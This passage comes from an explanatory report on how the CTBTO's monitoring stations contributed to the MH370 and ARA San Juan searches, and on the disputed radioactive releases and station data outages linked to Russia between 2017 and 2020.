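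This test also loses most of its power for MH370, as he acknowledged, because nobody knows where the aircraft hit the water. His looser estimate assumed eight signals in 20 minutes. If the possible crash sites covered 80 degrees as seen from Cape Leeuwin, an average of nearly two of eight signals from random directions would appear to come from the crash area by chance.

In the recordings from 8 March he found one candidate, a signal that reached Cape Leeuwin from a bearing of 306 degrees at about 00:54. If the sound came from the arc, it left about 17 minutes after the last satellite message. He calculated that, for the aircraft to be the source, it must have stayed in the air for at least ten minutes after that message, which is hard to reconcile with the steep descent that the ATSB inferred from the final transmissions. A fainter signal from 268 degrees arrived at 00:39, close to the expected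 time, but he said it needed more analysis. He could not confirm the 306-degree signal at Diego Garcia, where the air-gun noise was four to eight times as strong as the signal he expected.

*Unveiling Hydroacoustic Signatures of Aircraft Crashes*, Kadri's poster for the CTBTO's September 2025 conference in Vienna, states that no plausible signal at Cape Leeuwin falls within the expected window of time and direction. It does not explain why he no longer treats the 306-degree signal as a candidate, though the signal's late arrival is an obvious reason to discard it.

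Earlier, Kadri and colleagues had also re-examined the 301-degree signal that Curtin studied. From the way the signal's frequency changed as it arrived, they estimated that it originated about 1,900 kilometres from Cape Leeuwin between 01:11 and 01:16. Curtin had estimated that it originated nearly 5,000 kilometres away and more than half an hour earlier. Both estimates fit the bearing and the arrival time, so the choice between them depends entirely on how the analyst estimates the distance.

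Kadri obtained his recordings from the CTBTO and could not share them, but other researchers can use the Cape Leeuwin data that Australia has published to check the most important part of his work.

### Would the hydrophones have heard a crash?

The disagreement is mainly about how sound gets into the channel. Kadri points out that the route from the arc to Cape Leeuwin has only a minor rise in the sea floor and is half as long as the F-35's. But a clear route helps only sound that is already in the channel, and Duncan and Dall'Osto found that getting it there was the difficult step. Their modelling followed the north-western bearing, however, so it does not show how well sound from each part of the arc would have entered.

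He also argues from the energy of the impact. A 200-tonne aircraft hitting the water at 200 metres per second releases as much energy as a magnitude 3.2 earthquake, and Diego Garcia detected one of only magnitude 2.7 that same night from about 3,000 kilometres away. But an earthquake shakes the sea floor, including slopes that lie within the channel, so the comparison probably overstates how well the sound of a crash at the surface would carry.

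How the aircraft hit the water also affects whether hydrophones could have recorded the impact. Robert Parker, a former US Navy intelligence officer, told Popular Mechanics (*A New Clue From the Night MH370 Vanished*, 2026) that a controlled ditching would put no sound into the deep channel. Recovered debris is evidence against a ditching, since the ATSB concluded from it that the crew had not configured the aircraft for one.

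To find out, Kadri proposes that ships set off explosions along the seventh arc with about the energy of the crash, and that researchers compare the recordings with those of 2014. If the test signals were about as strong as the candidate signal he identified in 2024, that signal would deserve attention. If they were much stronger, investigators would have to re-examine the data behind the arc. His poster also suggests air guns as an alternative to explosions. The Argentine navy did something similar in the search for the submarine ARA San Juan, when it dropped a calibration grenade near the submarine's last known position.

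The experiment would be worth doing if the charges go off at or very near the surface. A charge that explodes several hundred metres down puts its sound straight into the sound channel, which would make a crash seem easier to detect than it was. The ships would also have to set off charges at several places along the arc, because the depth and slope of the sea floor vary. At Diego Garcia, only the southern hydrophones could record the charges until the CTBTO repairs the northern group's damaged cable.

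The result would affect how much the lack of a detection in 2014 counts against the satellite data. Nobody has measured how likely the Cape Leeuwin station was to detect a crash near the arc. Suppose the satellite data make it 95 per cent likely that the aircraft came down there. If the station would have detected nine out of ten such crashes, the lack of a detection lowers that figure to about 66 per cent. If it would have detected only two out of ten, the figure falls only to about 94 per cent.

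### Headlines and findings

Press coverage has repeatedly claimed more than the researchers did. Gizmodo's 2014 headline was *Researchers May Have "Heard" Flight MH370 Crash Into The Indian Ocean*, but the article called another source for the sound far more likely. Cardiff University announced Kadri's study in 2024 under the title *Underwater signals generated by open sea airplane crashes could be key*, though the text acknowledged that he had found only one, relatively weak signal. The Independent's *MH370* reported that the researchers believed they had identified a signal from the last stage of the flight. The study said that it did not definitively locate the crash.

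In July 2026 Popular Mechanics reported on an unpublished 2016 analysis by Jean-Yves Royer of the French research organization CNRS, under a headline saying that a new clue might "radically change the search". In 2014 Royer's team had eight hydrophones at six sites in the southern Indian Ocean, independent of the IMS. The instruments stored their recordings on board, so he had to wait until early 2015 to collect them, and the hydrophone nearest to the presumed crash area was lost during recovery. He tentatively identified five events from around the time of the disappearance. Two had already appeared in work based on CTBTO data, and none was an impact near the arc. Royer said that his analysis "didn't bring any new information relative to the CTBTO data", but it is useful as an independent check that the IMS stations did not miss something obvious.

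In the same article, Dall'Osto said that if the hydrophones detected the aircraft, "it wasn't on the seventh arc", and he thinks the north-western signal could be the impact. He and Duncan had not ruled this out in their earlier work, but they had judged seismic activity more likely, and the article contains no new measurement that would reverse that judgement.

### The search of the sea floor

Hydroacoustic evidence played no part in choosing where to search. The ATSB examined the recordings but listed them under "other information considered". It defined the search areas from the satellite-derived seventh arc, five independent analyses of the flight path and estimates of how far the aircraft could have travelled after its last message. Later refinements used studies of how debris had drifted to Africa and the islands of the western Indian Ocean. The 2017 report likewise discusses the hydroacoustic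 analysis among "other search area considerations" and adds three appendices on it. Leaving the recordings out of the choice was reasonable, because the only signal the ATSB might have followed pointed thousands of kilometres away from the seventh arc and had a more ordinary explanation.

The Australian-led search scanned more than 120,000 square kilometres of sea floor without finding the aircraft before Australia, Malaysia and China suspended it on 17 January 2017. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, covered more than 112,000 square kilometres in 2018 and did not find it either. In 2025 the company agreed with Malaysia to search a new area of 15,000 square kilometres for a fee of $70 million, payable only if it finds the wreckage.

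Ocean Infinity searched for four days in March 2025 and again from 31 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. Over those 28 days it covered about 7,571 square kilometres without a confirmed find, according to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026). In June 2026 Malaysia extended the company's contract to 30 June 2027 so that it could search the remaining 7,429 square kilometres, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (2026).

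Gartland (2026) reports in *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* that on 4 December 2026 Ocean Infinity's ship Armada 86 05 was approaching the area, and passengers' families had heard that the search would resume two days later. The remaining area includes a zone west of the arc, around 34°S, that extends one proposed by the independent investigators Bobby Ulich and Victor Iannello. Other investigators have used models of drifting debris, or records of amateur radio signals, to argue for places farther north along the arc. Dall'Osto thinks that if this search also fails, it may be time to look beyond the arc, at the place in the north-west where the 2014 sound appeared to come from.

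## Locating the submarine ARA San Juan, 2017 to 2021

In November 2017, IMS hydrophones recorded the loss of the ARA San Juan, an Argentine navy submarine that searchers later found. The diesel-electric submarine had left Ushuaia on 8 November for its home port of Mar del Plata with 44 people on board. On the night of 14 November, its captain reported that water had come in, apparently through the snorkel, and caused a short circuit and a fire in the forward battery compartment, which the crew brought under control. The navy received the submarine's last transmission at 10:19 UTC on 15 November, according to Dall'Osto in Acoustics Today (2019).

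### Eight days to report a sound

At 13:51 UTC, about three and a half hours after that transmission, something made a short, sharp noise under the sea near the submarine's last known position. The sound reached the hydrophones at Ascension Island, about 6,000 kilometres away, at around 14:58 and those at Crozet, about 7,800 kilometres away, at around 15:20.

The IDC's automatic processing did not report the event. Mario Zampolli, a hydroacoustic engineer at the CTBTO, explained in Scientific American's *How an Underwater Sensor Network Is Tracking Argentina's Lost Submarine* that the software is tuned to detect nuclear explosions, and that a more sensitive setting would give analysts too many false alarms. On 20 November, CTBTO staff began searching the recordings by hand, checking only sounds from directions that fitted the submarine's route. They found the pulse at both stations, and the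 CTBTO gave Argentina a position of 46.12°S, 59.69°W. Argentina made the event public on 23 November, eight days after the loss.

The next day CTBTO (2017) published the time and coordinates on its website. It said the signal had some features of an underwater explosion and did not resemble an earthquake or an animal, but it did not claim that the sound came from the submarine. Argentina, as a signatory, already had a right to the recordings, so the CTBTO could help by analyzing them without a new agreement.

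The Crozet station had been certified only in June 2017. *Analysis of Hydroacoustic Signals Associated to the Loss of the Argentinian ARA*, a presentation by a French team (Vergoz, Cansi and colleagues, 2019), showed that South Georgia blocked the path to the next nearest hydrophones, at Diego Garcia. If the submarine had been lost six months earlier, analysts would therefore have had a clear direct signal only from Ascension.

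### What two stations can tell

The three hydrophones in each group gave the direction of the sound, and the two directions crossed near the submarine's last known position. A half-degree error in direction shifts the line from Ascension by about 45 kilometres at the submarine, and the line from Crozet by about 52 kilometres.

Arrival times are more precise. If t is the unknown time of the event, R the distance to a station and c the average speed of sound on the way, the sound arrives at t + R/c. Subtracting one arrival time from the other removes t:

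Δ = R₂/c₂ − R₁/c₁

Vergoz and colleagues give the distances as 6,035 kilometres to Ascension and 7,760 to Crozet. At 1,485 metres per second on both routes, the sound would have reached Crozet a little over 19 minutes after Ascension. The actual gap was about 22 minutes, because the route to Crozet runs through colder water, where sound travels more slowly.

All the places that would produce the same gap lie on a curve. Seen from the wreck, the two stations are about 77 degrees apart, so an error of one second in the gap moves the curve sideways by

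1.485 / (2 × sin 38.7°) ≈ 1.2 kilometres

An analyst who ignored the difference between the two routes would have been wrong by two or three minutes, and so by about 180 kilometres.

Near the submarine, the curve of locations consistent with the arrival times runs almost east to west. The arrival times therefore fixed how far north or south the sound began, while the east-west position depended on the much less precise directions. As a result, the area that the CTBTO calculated was long and narrow. *CTBTO's contribution to the search of the missing Argentine submarine*, by Nielsen, Zampolli and colleagues, gives it as an ellipse extending 487 kilometres either side of the centre along its length but only 22 kilometres across, with the long axis pointing slightly south of east. The IDC's standard method assumes fixed errors for times and directions, so the ellipse does not shrink when the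 two signals agree well.

### A third arrival

Two arrival times cannot determine an event's latitude, longitude and time, as Dall'Osto explains in Acoustics Today, so analysts looked for a third arrival time.

A seismometer at Tornquist in Argentina, outside the IMS and less than 1,000 kilometres from the site, recorded a faint P wave that the pulse had sent through the rock by shaking the sea floor. Including this signal reduced the CTBTO's ellipse to semi-axes of 19 and 12 kilometres, about a fiftieth of the original area.

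Others found the extra arrival in the hydrophone recordings themselves. For several minutes after the main pulse, fainter copies reached Ascension that had bounced off islands, seamounts and the edge of South America. If an analyst knows where a copy was reflected, its delay behind the direct sound is

(distance from source to reflector + distance from reflector to station − direct distance) / c

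The time of the event again drops out, and the reflector does the work of another station.

The French team identified 14 late arrivals at the two stations but used only two, both faint, because those came from small features whose positions the team could pin down. A continental slope is hundreds of kilometres long, so an analyst cannot easily tell where on it the sound turned. Dall'Osto used the slope anyway, and he describes in Acoustics Today how he modelled sound climbing it at an angle, turning where the water becomes too shallow for it, and travelling back out to sea.

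### How the depth charge cancelled errors in sound speed

The speed of sound along each route was the largest remaining problem. Vergoz and colleagues put the uncertainty in their ocean models at 5 metres per second. An error of that size would change the travel time by about 14 seconds over the 6,035-kilometre route and by about 18 seconds over the colder route to Crozet. Either error would move the curve by roughly 17 to 22 kilometres.

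On 1 December an Argentine navy aircraft dropped a depth charge, with the explosive power of about 100 kilograms of TNT, some 40 kilometres from where the wreck turned out to be. Both stations heard it. Its sound had crossed practically the same water as the submarine's two weeks before, so any error in the assumed speed affected both almost equally. For a single station, the gap between the two arrivals is

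a_S − a_D = (t_S − t_D) + (R_S − R_D) / c

where a is the arrival time, t the time of the event and R the distance, with S for the submarine and D for the depth charge. The wreck is about 40 kilometres farther from Ascension than the charge was. An error of 5 metres per second therefore changes the last term by less than a tenth of a second, instead of 14 seconds.

The navy knew where the charge fell, but not exactly when it went off. The French team had six unknowns: the latitude, longitude and time of the submarine's signal, the time of the charge, and the speed of sound on each of the two routes. They had seven arrival times, four from the submarine and three from the charge. That is enough for a solution, but leaves only one spare measurement to check it.

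The correction works only when applied to arrival times, not to estimated positions. Nielsen and colleagues reported that the IDC's standard method had placed the depth charge 37 kilometres east of its declared position. Moving the submarine's estimated position west by the same amount would have put it about 40 kilometres from the wreck, twice as far away as before. Each position also contained errors from measuring its own signal, and these did not cancel.

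### The estimates compared with the wreck

The wreck lies at about 45.95°S, 59.77°W, at a depth of 920 metres. The distances in the first two rows of the table follow from coordinates given by CTBTO staff. The distances in the last three rows are the researchers' own, including those in *Seismic and hydroacoustic observations from recent underwater events in the South Atlantic* (Heyburn, Bowers and Green, 2020).

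| Estimate | Data used | Distance from wreck |
|---|---|---|
| CTBTO, November 2017 | Two hydrophone stations | 20 km |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Two hydrophone stations and one seismic station | 19 km |
| Heyburn and colleagues | Two hydrophone and two seismic stations | Within 10 km |
| Acoustics Today | Hydrophones, with sound bent by the continental slope | A few km |
| Vergoz and colleagues | Hydrophones, with two reflections and the depth charge | 3.5 km |

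The CTBTO's estimate was off by 20 kilometres at a range of 6,000, which is very good. Almost all of the error was north-south, the direction in which the arrival times should have been most reliable. It corresponds to about 15 seconds in the difference between arrival times at the two stations, which could have come from assuming a sound speed 5 metres per second too high or too low on either route.

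The better results in the lower half of the table deserve less credit as predictions. The French team presented its location in June 2019, seven months after Ocean Infinity found the wreck. The team had chosen two of 14 reflections, and it is hard to tell how much knowing the wreck's position influenced that choice, even unconsciously. Heyburn's 2019 paper, *Hydroacoustic Observations from Recent Small Underwater Events in the South Atlantic Ocean*, used standard methods and gave coordinates about 11 kilometres from the wreck. A convincing test of the more elaborate methods would be to have analysts locate another known explosion without being told where it was.

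### Why the search took a year

The CTBTO's first estimate of the submarine's position was only 20 kilometres from the wreck, but nobody knew that at the time, and the estimate had an uncertainty ellipse of some 34,000 square kilometres. Ocean Infinity later searched with five underwater robots and scanned 21,000 square kilometres in 60 days, according to Acoustics Today, or about 350 a day. At that rate, scanning the whole ellipse would have taken more than three months.

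The smaller ellipse, calculated with data from the seismic station, would have taken about two days to search. But the wreck lay 19 kilometres from its centre, in a direction where its edge was only about 16 kilometres out, so a search confined to the ellipse would have stopped some three kilometres short. A 90 per cent ellipse should miss one time in ten, so the miss was not surprising, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on a small ellipse.

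The sea floor was the other difficulty. *Ocean Infinity's hunt for the Submarine San Juan* (Maslin, 2020) describes a steep slope cut by trenches and covered with rocks the size and shape of a submarine. Ocean Infinity started in early September 2018 and agreed to bear the cost if it found nothing. It spent the first ten to twelve days searching the three areas that seemed most promising, found nothing, and then widened the search. The crew inspected 23 sonar contacts that turned out to be something else, while four relatives of the lost sailors watched on board.

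The twenty-fourth object was the submarine. The main part of the hull was deformed and lay along the crest of a ridge, so even then the analysts could not tell whether it was rock. A camera vehicle confirmed the find on the night of 16 to 17 November 2018. Maslin reports that the wreck was in the area the searchers had rated most likely. Recognising it was evidently as hard as choosing where to look, and a more accurate position would have helped mainly by letting the searchers examine fewer rocks more closely.

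Nine months had passed before the robots arrived. The first search, with ships and aircraft from many countries, began as a rescue, but the navy gave up hope of survivors after 15 days. Once the wreck was found, Argentina's defence minister said the country had no means to raise it (Negron, 2018, *Argentine submarine wreck found one year after disappearance*).

### Explosion or implosion?

An explosion on board could have destroyed the San Juan, or the submarine could have sunk so deep that it imploded, its hull crushed by the water. For a year the recordings were the only direct evidence. Zampolli was sure that the event was not natural but would not name a cause, saying it was "really very difficult to say that this was an explosion".

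The most useful clue was an echo. An underwater explosion produces a bubble of hot gas that expands, collapses under the water's pressure and sends out a second pulse as it rebounds. The interval T in seconds depends on the charge W in kilograms of TNT and the depth d in metres:

T ≈ 2.11 × W^(1/3) / (d + 10)^(5/6)

A 102-kilogram charge at a depth of 30 metres should produce an echo after 0.46 seconds, and recordings of the depth charge showed one after 0.45. The submarine's signal also had an echo, after about a third of a second. If the signal came from an explosion, that delay would fit about 490 kilograms at a depth of 100 metres or about 12 tonnes at 390 metres, so the echo could not determine depth and energy separately.

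The French team used the delay to test whether the source was an explosion. A gas bubble radiates evenly, so its echo should have the same delay in every direction, and for the depth charge it did, to within a thousandth of a second. For the submarine the delay ranged from 0.314 to 0.354 seconds, depending on the station and the reflection. Vergoz and colleagues concluded that the source was not an explosion and suggested two implosions very close together in space and time. If two sources a distance s apart go off one after the other, the delay differs by 2s/c between the two directions along the line joining them, where c is the speed of sound in water. A range of 0.04 seconds puts them at least 30 metres apart, which would fit two sections of a hull some 67 metres long. The team described this part of the work as unfinished. Nielsen and colleagues had originally reported the same delay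 at both stations, but CTBTO staff later also found a slight difference and reached a similar conclusion about whether the source was an explosion.

Estimates of the energy disagree widely. Heyburn and colleagues compared the submarine's signals with those of the depth charge and estimated an acoustic release equivalent to about 428 kilograms of TNT. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *ARA San Juan* (2018) reposted an analysis, attributed to the retired US naval acoustics specialist Bruce Rule, that put the energy at 12,500 pounds (5.7 tonnes) of TNT and the collapse at a depth of 1,275 feet (389 metres).

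Part of the gap is a matter of definition, since only some of the energy of a collapse becomes sound. Rule's figure still looks too high. The most energy the sea can release by crushing a hull is the water pressure multiplied by the hull's volume. At the pressure he gives, 570 pounds per square inch, the submarine's submerged volume of roughly 2,300 cubic metres yields about 9 billion joules, or only 2.1 tonnes of TNT. The actual energy released must have been lower, because machinery and water filled part of the hull.

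The loudness of the signal is a poor guide to the depth of its source. According to the CTBTO's modelling, sound from a source at 50 metres arrives at Ascension some 15 decibels weaker than the same sound from 500 metres, because less of it enters the deep sound channel. That is a factor of about 30 in energy, so the submarine's louder signal does not prove a more powerful event than the depth charge. Below about 300 metres, depth makes little difference to loudness. Maslin gives the submarine's crush depth as around 596 metres, some 200 metres deeper than Rule's figure for the collapse. The hydrophone data cannot show which is right.

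After the wreck was found, the navy confirmed that the San Juan had imploded. The recordings cannot explain why it sank, because the sound came only when the hull failed. An Argentine legislative commission drew on other evidence and reported in 2019 that water in the ventilation system had started a battery fire the night before, and that budget limits and naval inefficiency had contributed to the loss. The captain had meant to dive to 40 metres to inspect the damage. Nobody has established what happened between his last message and 13:51.

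### What the recordings added

Dall'Osto, writing in Acoustics Today, calls the location of the sound "the crucial piece of evidence" that led to the submarine's discovery. He works with these data, so he is not a neutral judge, but the description is fair, except that the searchers also had fixes from the submarine's Iridium satellite telephone, which appear beside the acoustic estimates on Ocean Infinity's search map. The wreck was also close to the last known position, so a search that started there and assumed a sudden loss would have begun in roughly the right place.

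Without the time of the sound, the submarine might have sailed on with a broken radio, and the possible area would have stretched along the rest of its route to Mar del Plata. But the sound came only three and a half hours after the last fix. At its top surface speed of 28 kilometres an hour, the submarine could have gone no more than about 100 kilometres in that time, which leaves a circle of about 31,000 square kilometres around the fix. If the CTBTO's ellipse crossed the middle of that circle, the overlap was about 8,600 square kilometres, which Ocean Infinity's robots could search in 25 days, compared with 88 for the whole circle. The hydrophones thus saved perhaps two months of searching and showed that the loss was sudden.

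It is harder to say how this affected Argentina's support for the CTBTO. Four days after the announcement, Zampolli said that the search teams "seemed to be interested" but had sent no feedback. Nielsen and colleagues wrote that the CTBTO had kept the Argentine authorities continuously informed, but this is the organization's own account. Argentina had ratified the treaty long before, so any increase in its support would have to show in something other than ratification.

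The effect is easier to see among specialists. The French national data centre took up the case after Zerbo tweeted about the signal, and scientists at Blacknest, the British centre for detecting nuclear tests, and at the University of Washington analysed it independently. The CTBTO also paid to extend a French program, which measures the direction of incoming signals, to hydrophone data. The program is part of the software package the CTBTO gives to national data centres, so even member states with no interest in the submarine now have a better tool for locating underwater explosions.

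## Unexplained releases and stations that stopped sending data, 2017 to 2020

Argentina wanted the CTBTO's help in finding its submarine, but a government has less reason to welcome such help when the data point to an accident of its own. In 2017 and 2020, radioactive material in the air over Europe led investigators towards Russia, which denied any incident. In August 2019, most of Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data after an explosion at a missile test site.

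### Ruthenium-106 over Europe, 2017

In late September and October 2017, instruments across the northern hemisphere detected ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission that does not occur in nature. *Source Localization of Ruthenium-106 Detections in Autumn 2017 Using Inverse Modelling* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues) reports that national networks and the IMS both recorded it, along with the shorter-lived ruthenium-103. *Tracing back the elevated Ru-106 measurements in Europe* (Maurer, Baumann-Stanzer and colleagues, 2018) gives the highest reading as 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre, from a daily sample in Romania. France's radiation protection institute, IRSN (2018), saw no danger to health at such levels but thought that such a wide spread implied a large release.

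The isotopes narrowed down the type of source. A damaged reactor would also have released caesium and iodine, and a nuclear explosion a much wider mixture, so ruthenium on its own suggested a plant that handles spent fuel. The two ruthenium isotopes also act as a clock. Their half-lives are 39.26 and 373.6 days, so once fuel has left a reactor the ratio of the first to the second halves every

1 / (1/39.26 − 1/373.6) ≈ 44 days

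After 18 months, the ratio is less than a five-thousandth of what it was, so an investigator who measures it can tell whether the material came from a recently running reactor or from old fuel.

Investigators then used wind models and the pattern of readings to look for the source of the release. Chemistry World reported that Greenpeace Russia had pointed to high concentrations around Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent fuel. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, insisted that none of its facilities had had an incident. In July 2019 a team led by Olivier Masson of IRSN published an analysis of more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries. World Nuclear News summarised the analysis in *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

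With so many other readings, the investigators could probably have traced the cloud to the Urals without the IMS. Russia also could not stop the cloud from reaching other countries' filters.

### The explosion near Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a navy test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees and reportedly two military personnel. Rosatom said they had been working on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine. Two days later the CTBTO announced that four of its stations had recorded the event, according to The Moscow Times (2019). *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, a scientist's page on the University of Vienna website, lists one seismic and three infrasound stations, although Ukraine's delegate later spoke of three seismic stations.

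The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR detected the explosion on its own instruments. It also detected a weaker signal about two hours later, which led to reports of a second blast. NORSAR's *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported* says this signal may have come from mining in Finland.

The evidence of radioactivity came from Severodvinsk, a city about 25 kilometres to the east, where radiation briefly rose to as much as 16 times the normal level, according to Roshydromet, Russia's weather agency. On 26 August Roshydromet named four isotopes it had detected there: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. All are fission products, so they point to a reactor rather than the alternative, a nuclear battery, which draws heat from natural radioactive decay without a chain reaction.

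In October 2019, US official Thomas DiNanno told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test (RFE/RL's *U.S. Concludes White Sea Radiation Explosion Came During Russian Nuclear-Missile Recovery* (2019)).

### Which stations stopped sending data

By 13 August, only two of Russia's seven working radionuclide stations were sending data to Vienna, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). Early press reports mentioned four failures because the CTBTO had not yet named Peleduy. The arrival dates in the table come from a simulation of the plume that Zerbo published on Twitter on 18 August.

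| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Still off on 21 August |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Still off on 21 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Reports conflict |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Sending again by 20 August |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not given | Sending again by 20 August |

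The stations at Ussuriysk and on Kamchatka, far from the plume, kept working throughout, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Meduza also lists Zalesovo, in the Altai region, as one of the two stations that had returned by 20 August, but Zerbo, who was in a better position to know, named Peleduy and Bilibino. It is unclear when the other three resumed. Ukraine complained about the missing data at a session of Working Group B that began on 26 August, as Ukrinform reported in *Ukraine concerned about lack of monitoring data after radioactive incident in Russia* (2019).

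In his message of 18 August, Zerbo wrote that the CTBTO was analysing data from stations in or near the plume's possible path, that it was dealing with "technical problems" at two stations, and that member states had access to all the data. The next day, a spokeswoman told reporters about Bilibino and Zalesovo. The CTBTO did not publish any readings from stations in Mongolia or northern China, which Meduza thought were best placed outside Russia to sample the plume.

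### Technical fault or deliberate withholding?

The Russian operators told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues". Some evidence supports this. Two stations came back within about a week and began sending the missing data, and Zerbo thanked the operators for "excellent cooperation & support", according to Finnegan (2019), *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*. Bilibino, in far eastern Siberia, lay outside the simulated plume, so Russia had little to gain by switching it off (though according to the University of Vienna page, the plume might have reached it after 15 August). A fault in a shared communications link could also have cut off several stations at once.

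The timing is the main evidence against a fault. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo all stopped on the day the plume was due or the day before. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reported a calculation by his colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. As a rough check, if each of the seven stations had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given few days, the chance that at least five would fail together is about six in a million. This makes coincidence very unlikely but does not rule out a shared fault, because the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Anyone proposing a shared fault would have to explain why the stations failed in two groups three days apart, and why Ussuriysk and Kamchatka did not fail.

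Russia also had a motive to withhold the data. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, said that an expert can tell what kind of accident occurred from the isotopes present and their proportions (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*). An unnamed nuclear industry source told Interfax that the stations' transmissions might have been stopped deliberately to hide this information from other countries, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019).

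The nearest stations mattered most because some of the evidence decays quickly. Strontium-91 has a half-life of about 9.7 hours. The plume would have reached Dubna some 54 hours after the explosion, with about 2 per cent of its strontium-91 left, and Ulaanbaatar after ten days, with practically none. More than half of the barium-140, which has a half-life of nearly 13 days, would have remained by then, but the plume would have been much more dilute.

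Roshydromet's list of isotopes is some evidence against a cover-up, since Russia itself published the data that showed fission. But Pollack pointed out that the list was not enough to say much else about the device. The data came from a city 25 kilometres away, and a list of four isotopes without their proportions gives far less information than a full spectrum would.

DiNanno said without qualification that Russia's immediate reaction had been to cover up the accident and shut off the stations (Business Insider). He spoke for a government then in dispute with Moscow over arms control, and Reuters reported in August that the cause of the outage was unclear. Deliberate withholding seems the more likely explanation, at least for Dubna and Kirov, but nobody has proved it.

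The missing samples could have settled much of the question. A broken data link does not stop a station's pump or destroy its filters. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, a non-proliferation institute in California, thought the stations had probably kept recording. If Russia had promptly sent complete readings from Dubna and Kirov for 10 to 12 August, the technical explanation would have been much more credible.

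### Is sending data voluntary?

On 20 August Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, defended Russia on legal grounds, telling Interfax that handing over data from its stations was "entirely voluntary for any country". He also said that the accident "should have no connection" to the CTBTO, whose mandate covered nuclear testing and not weapons development (VOA's *Russia to Nuclear Test Ban Monitor* (2019)).

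A CTBTO spokesperson conceded the first point to Finnegan, agreeing that data sharing is "not binding", partly because the treaty is not in force.

Ryabkov's second point is weaker. The accident was not a nuclear test, but the Secretariat and the member states need measurements to tell a missile reactor from a bomb. If a host may withhold data whenever it considers an event to be outside the treaty, it alone decides whether the event was a test, which the network is meant to establish.

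Russia gave the IAEA a similar reply. A 1986 convention requires states to notify the agency of accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders. According to Webb, the Russian emergencies ministry said the convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

### Isotopes in Stockholm, 2020

On 22 and 23 June 2020 the IMS station in Stockholm detected caesium-134, caesium-137 and ruthenium-103. Zerbo announced this on Twitter on 26 June with a map of where the material might have come from. Most of the area was in Russia, but it also included parts of Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway (ScienceAlert's *Unexpected radiation spike detected over Europe, authorities say*, 2020). He wrote that the source was most likely civil and the levels harmless, and that locating the source more precisely than the likely region was outside the CTBTO's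 mandate (Vice's *Nuclear Radiation Is Floating Above Northern Europe and Nobody Knows Why*).

According to Rofer (2020), Finland's radiation authority also found the three isotopes, along with cobalt-60, in Helsinki on 16 and 17 June, and a CTBTO station and Norwegian stations had detected iodine-131 in the far north earlier that month. Estonia reported detections too.

Power Technology (2020) reported that the Dutch public health institute thought the mixture suggested a damaged fuel element in a nuclear plant. In August, Rofer concluded that "the finger points to Russia". Russia denied any incident. On 27 June, the day after journalists asked it about Zerbo's tweet, the IAEA had asked 44 governments in the region whether they had made similar measurements (IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in Europe* (2020)).

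The case against Russia was weaker in 2020 than in 2017. *Event Analysis of CTBT Relevant Radionuclides Detected in the Nordic Region 2020* (2021) gave the source as still unknown. It also reported that a laboratory cut the Stockholm filter in two and found all the radioactivity in one half. The radioactivity must have been in a few "hot" particles. Transport models treat a reading as the average concentration in the air, but when a few particles carry all the radioactivity, whether a filter catches one is largely a matter of chance. An estimate of the release's size based on that filter could therefore be badly wrong.

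### The argument over publicity

One argument for speaking openly is that it shows people what the network can do. Zerbo's tweet in 2020 set off the IAEA's inquiry within a day. In 2019 officials in signatory states could see that data were missing, but the public learned of it from the CTBTO. Jeffrey Lewis, a colleague of Pellegrino's, wrote that "making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification". On this view the gap in the data was useful evidence, but only because people knew about it. Publicity can also help the state under suspicion. In October 2024, when two earthquakes in Iran led to rumours of secret nuclear tests, the Secretariat publicly countered the rumours.

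Governments may still see such statements as an intrusion. According to Webb, Russia accused the CTBTO of meddling by sharing information with the public. In *Science-Based Truth During Mis/Dis-Information Crises*, a 2025 conference talk, Avar proposed a larger public role for the organization once the treaty is in force, but warned that comments on particular states could look like interference. Governments might also object if it released technical findings before they had responded at home, Avar said.

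The treaty encourages states to clear up doubts among themselves before they ask for an inspection. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) found that this procedure had received far less attention than the stations and inspections. It would be of little use for a reactor leak because it is meant to settle suspicions of a banned explosion.

Critics also worry that publicity gives hosts a motive to withhold data. The dates do not support this for 2019, because Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data eight days before Zerbo's tweet. If Russia wanted to protect the design of a missile engine, public silence from the CTBTO would not have helped, because the United States, as a signatory, would still have received the data. Publicity would be a stronger motive after a civil accident, when a government mainly has to fear embarrassment.

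Even when information is kept confidential, governments may not act on it. The Washington Times (2019), citing unnamed officials, reported that State Department arms control staff had held back the US finding on Nyonoksa for at least six weeks to avoid harming talks with Moscow.

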